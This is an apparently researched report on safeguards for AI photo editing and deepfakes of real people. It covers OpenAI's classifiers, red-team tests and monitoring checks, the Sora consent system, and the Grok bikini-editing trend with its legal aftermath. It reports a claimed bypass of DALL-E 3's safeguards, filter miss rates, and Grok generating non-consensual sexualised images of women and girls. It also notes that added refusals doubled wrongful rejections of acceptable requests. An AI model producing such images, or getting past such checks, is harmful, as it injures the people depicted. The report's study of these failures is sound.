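Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, said the danger had been clear before the images spread. In a letter to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general, quoted by GeekWire, Jones reported finding a way around DALL-E 3's safeguards in early December 2023 and telling both companies. Jones publicly urged OpenAI's board to withdraw the model, but deleted the post after a manager said Microsoft's lawyers demanded it. Both companies replied that they had investigated and that the technique did not bypass their safety systems.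 GeekWire's account does not describe the technique, so readers could not judge from it who was right. In March 2024, Jones took the complaint to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The commission confirmed receiving Jones's letter to it but declined to comment further, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024).

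## Editing real people's photographs in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT an image generator called 4o image generation, after GPT-4o, the model it was built into. It accepted photographs, which DALL-E 3 apparently had not done at launch. A user could upload one or more pictures and describe the result they wanted. Unlike DALL-E 2's Edit and Variations tools, the generator could redraw a whole photograph to match that description.

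OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) acknowledges that, without safety controls, the model could alter photographs in ways that harm the people in them.

### Adults, children and public figures

At launch, OpenAI let users edit photographs of adults but not realistic pictures of children. A classifier labeled every upload as showing no realistic person, a realistic adult, or a realistic child. If a picture showed both an adult and a child, the classifier was meant to label it as a child. The rule therefore excluded many of the family photographs that OpenAI had mentioned when it lifted the upload block in September 2022.

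OpenAI tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 images. It recognised 97% of the 1,113 realistic pictures of children, missing about 33. The company had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so it made more mistakes on pictures of adults. It labelled only 77.6% of those correctly, and about one in five of the pictures it labelled as children were something else.

OpenAI had tried to stop DALL-E 3 from generating images of public figures, but it allowed 4o image generation to depict adult public figures by name unless they opted out. OpenAI said this would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang attributed the more permissive policies partly to "progress toward more precise technical levers" and rejected the idea that OpenAI was lowering its safety standards. But an opt-out only helps people who know it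 exists, and OpenAI offered it only to public figures. Anyone else could report abuse through the help centre.

In tests based on conversations written by outside red teamers, filters on prompts and outputs prevented prohibited images 95.5% of the time. Letting ChatGPT refuse requests as well raised this to 97.1%, removing about a third of the remaining unsafe results. But the share of acceptable requests that the system carried out fell from 94.1% to 85.6%, so wrongful rejections more than doubled. On red teamers' tests involving erotic content, the full system succeeded 97.9% of the time. OpenAI gave no separate figure for edits of real people's photographs.

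Such a figure would have been hard to interpret anyway because, as OpenAI conceded, users might bully someone with pictures whose meaning "would only be apparent to the intended recipient". The picture of a sick colleague on a beach is similar, but the employer is the one who understands its meaning.

### The "explicit consent" rule

In its guidance page *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, last updated in July 2025, OpenAI told users not to edit images of any real individual "without their explicit consent". This was stricter than the 2022 consent rule because consent had to be explicit, so a user could not just assume a friend's consent. It also applied to harmless edits, such as brightening the background of a group photograph.

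Under the guidance, a user could type a senator's name to request a picture without the senator's permission, unless the senator had opted out. Editing a photograph of the same senator required explicit consent, even though the two pictures might look equally real.

OpenAI does not appear to check for consent before ChatGPT edits a photograph. Its *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, lists automated detection, user reports and human review of flagged material, none of which involves contacting the person in the picture. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on complaints, as it did in 2022.

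### Sora 2 and permission to use a likeness

OpenAI was more careful with video. When it released Sora, its first video generator, in December 2024, only a small group of invited testers could make videos of people. ABC News' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* quotes the company's concerns about "misappropriation of likeness and deepfakes".

Its successor, Sora 2, came out on 30 September 2025 with a social media app for sharing videos. OpenAI again restricted uploads of images of realistic people, and it blocked all video uploads. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) gives the reasons as non-consensual use of people's likenesses and misleading videos. Sora 2 produced realistic video with matching sound, so a fake could include a person's face, voice and movements. OpenAI also blocked requests to depict public figures.

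Users could appear in videos through a Sora app feature called cameo, later renamed characters. They first recorded themselves in the app so that OpenAI could capture their face and voice and check that the person giving permission was the person being shown. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), users decided who could use their likeness, could withdraw permission at any time, and could see every video that included them, even other people's unposted drafts. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported that people were notified when someone used their cameo and could delete the video.

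This is close to the live check that OpenAI could have used for DALL-E 2. It would have stopped Ana's former colleague, who could not have recorded Ana's face without her help. It also solved the problem of the victim not knowing about the picture. But nobody could include a grandparent who did not use the app.

To test its safeguards, OpenAI ran thousands of prompts collected from red teamers through a version of the model without its usual refusals. The safeguards blocked 98.4% of sexual content that used someone's likeness and 96.0% of other sexual content.

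The arguments that followed were mostly about people who had never made a cameo. A system based on consent has to recognise these people too, and some of them are dead and cannot opt in. OpenAI's block on public figures did not cover historical ones, and users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his estate found disrespectful. OpenAI paused videos of King in October 2025 at the estate's request. That month it also strengthened its safeguards after Sora 2 produced the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission.

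OpenAI later eased the restriction on photographs. By 23 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could upload pictures of family and friends and turn them into videos after attesting that the people shown had agreed. OpenAI filtered these videos more strictly than those made with characters, and more strictly still if the picture showed a child or a young-looking person. It also added a watermark whenever someone shared them. But an attestation is only the user's word, so Ana's colleague could have given one.

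The day after the change, OpenAI said it was closing the app, which AP (2026) reported had "raised alarms in Hollywood and elsewhere". The app shut on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for developers' access.

### Checks before, during and after generation

While OpenAI was restricting faces in video, its image models were getting better at preserving them. OpenAI said that GPT-Image-1.5, released in December 2025, kept "important details like facial likeness consistent across edits", which is equally useful for trying on hairstyles and making fakes. *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT image generator makes faking photos easy*, an article about the release, noted that the filters usually blocked sexual and violent pictures but that users could still make embarrassing images of people without their consent.

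ChatGPT Images 2.0 followed on 21 April 2026. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the model warns that its greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, and describes three checks:

1. Before the request reaches the image model, classifiers read it and refuse it if it appears to break the rules.
2. A separate model, trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, then examines the text and any uploaded photographs. It can stop the generation at this point.
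3. The same monitoring model examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

To test its checks on prompts and images, OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader judged each result ten times and took the consensus. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 images broke the rules. The image check would have caught 598 of these and the prompt check 529. Together they would have caught 658, or 96.1%, and missed 27.

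Two checks help most when they make different mistakes. The image check missed 12.7% of the forbidden pictures and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, about 2.9% of the pictures, or 20, would have got past both. Instead 27 did, which suggests that some requests were hard for both checks.

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, in which the model reasons about a request before drawing. OpenAI trained it to turn a bad request into an acceptable picture, so only 6.7% of its images in this mode broke the rules, against 22.0% in standard mode. The checks caught a smaller share of the forbidden images than in standard mode, 87.5%, but the share of all images that were both forbidden and missed was almost the same, at about 0.8% in thinking mode and 0.9% in standard mode.

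These results combine violence, sexual content and every other category. They also depend on which violations the grader could recognise. An edit that broke only the consent rule, such as a pleasant picture of someone on a beach, would presumably have counted as a success.

### OpenAI's current model and rules

ChatGPT Images 2.5, released on 8 September 2026, added a check that considers the uploaded photograph and the prompt together. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) says the check is meant to detect malicious edits. Considering both together makes sense because an ordinary portrait is harmless, and a request to change an outfit may be too, but the combination can be sexual harassment. The check still cannot determine whether a photograph of Ana was uploaded by her friend or her former colleague.

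OpenAI tested two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, on another set of hostile prompts. Sunburst showed the user a forbidden image 1.09% of the time and Flare 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. The differences were not statistically significant. One category included "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", and Sunburst failed on 1.64% of the prompts in that category. But the category also covered religious satire and attempts to bypass the safeguards, among other things, so the figure is weak evidence of how Sunburst handles real people in particular.

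OpenAI released Images 2.6, its newest image model, on 4 November. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) promises more precise editing and reports that people now make four billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. Two months earlier, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) put the number at more than three billion. Four billion a week is over 570 million a day, nearly 300 times the two million a day that DALL-E 2 was producing in late September 2022. If one in a million of these images were a harmful edit, there would be about 570 harmful edits a day.

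The rules in force since 20 November 2026 are narrower than the July 2025 guidance. OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A realistic picture of a colleague on a beach, made without consent, is still forbidden, but an obvious cartoon of the same colleague may not be. Other clauses prohibit harassment, defamation, impersonation and non-consensual intimate content, so a cruel cartoon could still break the rules. The emphasis has moved from whether the person agreed to whether the picture could fool anyone, which a reviewer can at least judge by looking at it.

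### Grok

The clearest evidence of what happens when photo editing has weak limits comes from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Most of the targets were women and girls. Cases surfaced in May 2025, and the practice had become a trend by late December.

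Several groups tried to measure it:

- Reuters counted 102 attempts to put women in bikinis during ten minutes on 2 January 2026.
- An analysis covering 24 hours from 5 to 6 January estimated that Grok was making 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, 84 times as many as the five largest deepfake websites combined.
- In a sample of 20,000 images made between 25 December and 1 January, about 2% of the people shown appeared to be 18 or younger.

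The first two figures are both large for a single tool, but they are far apart, since 102 attempts in ten minutes is only about 600 an hour. Reuters counted one kind of request, while the later analysis covered suggestive images in general, and interest may have grown after the press coverage.

xAI's first response, on 9 January, was to stop Grok's account on X from posting generated images in reply to people who did not pay. Everyone could still edit pictures through another button on X and through Grok's own app. On 14 January the company said that X users would no longer be able to use Grok to put real people in revealing clothes, but CBS News reported nearly two weeks later that this was still possible. WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on Grok in June.

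Governments responded faster than they had to earlier deepfakes. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and restored access within weeks. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general followed two days later, and the European Commission announced its own on 26 January. French authorities searched X's Paris offices in February. Victims also sued, including three teenagers in Tennessee who said a Grok user had turned pictures of them into child sexual abuse images.

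The Grok case weakens Farid's 2022 argument that one company's safeguards hardly matter once an unrestricted tool exists. Websites for undressing people in photographs already existed when the Grok trend began, yet Grok produced many times more images than the largest of them. The reason seems to be convenience. The photographs were already on X, users could request an edit by replying to a post, and the result was immediately visible to other users. Grok is therefore only partly comparable to ChatGPT, which does not post its images beneath the victim's own photographs.

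In December 2025 WIRED reported that, in its limited tests, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini had also turned photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. The tests show that the safeguards could fail, but not how often. A fair comparison would require sending the same photographs and requests to all three tools and counting the refusals.

### What the law requires

Most of the new laws on deepfakes deal with intimate images. They place duties on different people, and several came into effect only recently.

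| Law | Whom it binds | Main requirement | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish images | Not to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images without consent, including realistic fakes | Since May 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms | To remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request | Since May 2026 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | People who make or request images | Not to create, or ask for, fake intimate images of an adult without consent | Since early 2026 |
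| UK Online Safety Act 2023 | People who share images, and platforms | Not to share intimate images without consent; platforms must tackle illegal content | Since 2024 for sharing and 2025 for platforms |
| EU directive on violence against women (2024) | People who publish images | Not to make and publish fake intimate images without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm | Member states have until June 2027 to adopt it |
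| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms | To act on reports of illegal content; the largest must also assess and reduce risks | Fully since February 2024 |
| EU AI Act | Developers and professional users | Developers must mark AI-made images; professional users must disclose deepfakes | The 2024 text set August 2026 as the start date |

The American law punishes publishing a fake intimate picture, or threatening to, but not making one. Someone who makes such a picture of a colleague and keeps it on a laptop does not break that law. In England and Wales, it is a crime to make the picture or to ask someone else to make it. The rule on requests matters for Grok because its users typed a request and the software made the picture.

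Many of the Grok images of adults show people in bikinis and probably fall outside the American definition of an intimate image, which requires nudity or sexually explicit conduct. The British definition is wider and can include underwear and transparent clothing.

These laws place fewer duties on developers than on users and platforms, although a platform such as X can be part of the same business as the developer. The AI Act's marking rule helps people identify a fake but does not stop anyone from making one. In January 2026 the British government announced plans to ban apps designed to undress people in photographs. In March the European Parliament and the EU's governments each backed amending the AI Act to ban AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images.

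Data protection law might help the colleague on the beach, although none of the laws on intimate images would, because a recognisable photograph is personal data whether or not the person is dressed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, binds companies that process such data, including developers, but exempts purely personal activity by individuals. Ireland's data protection regulator began investigating X under the GDPR in February 2026. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law.
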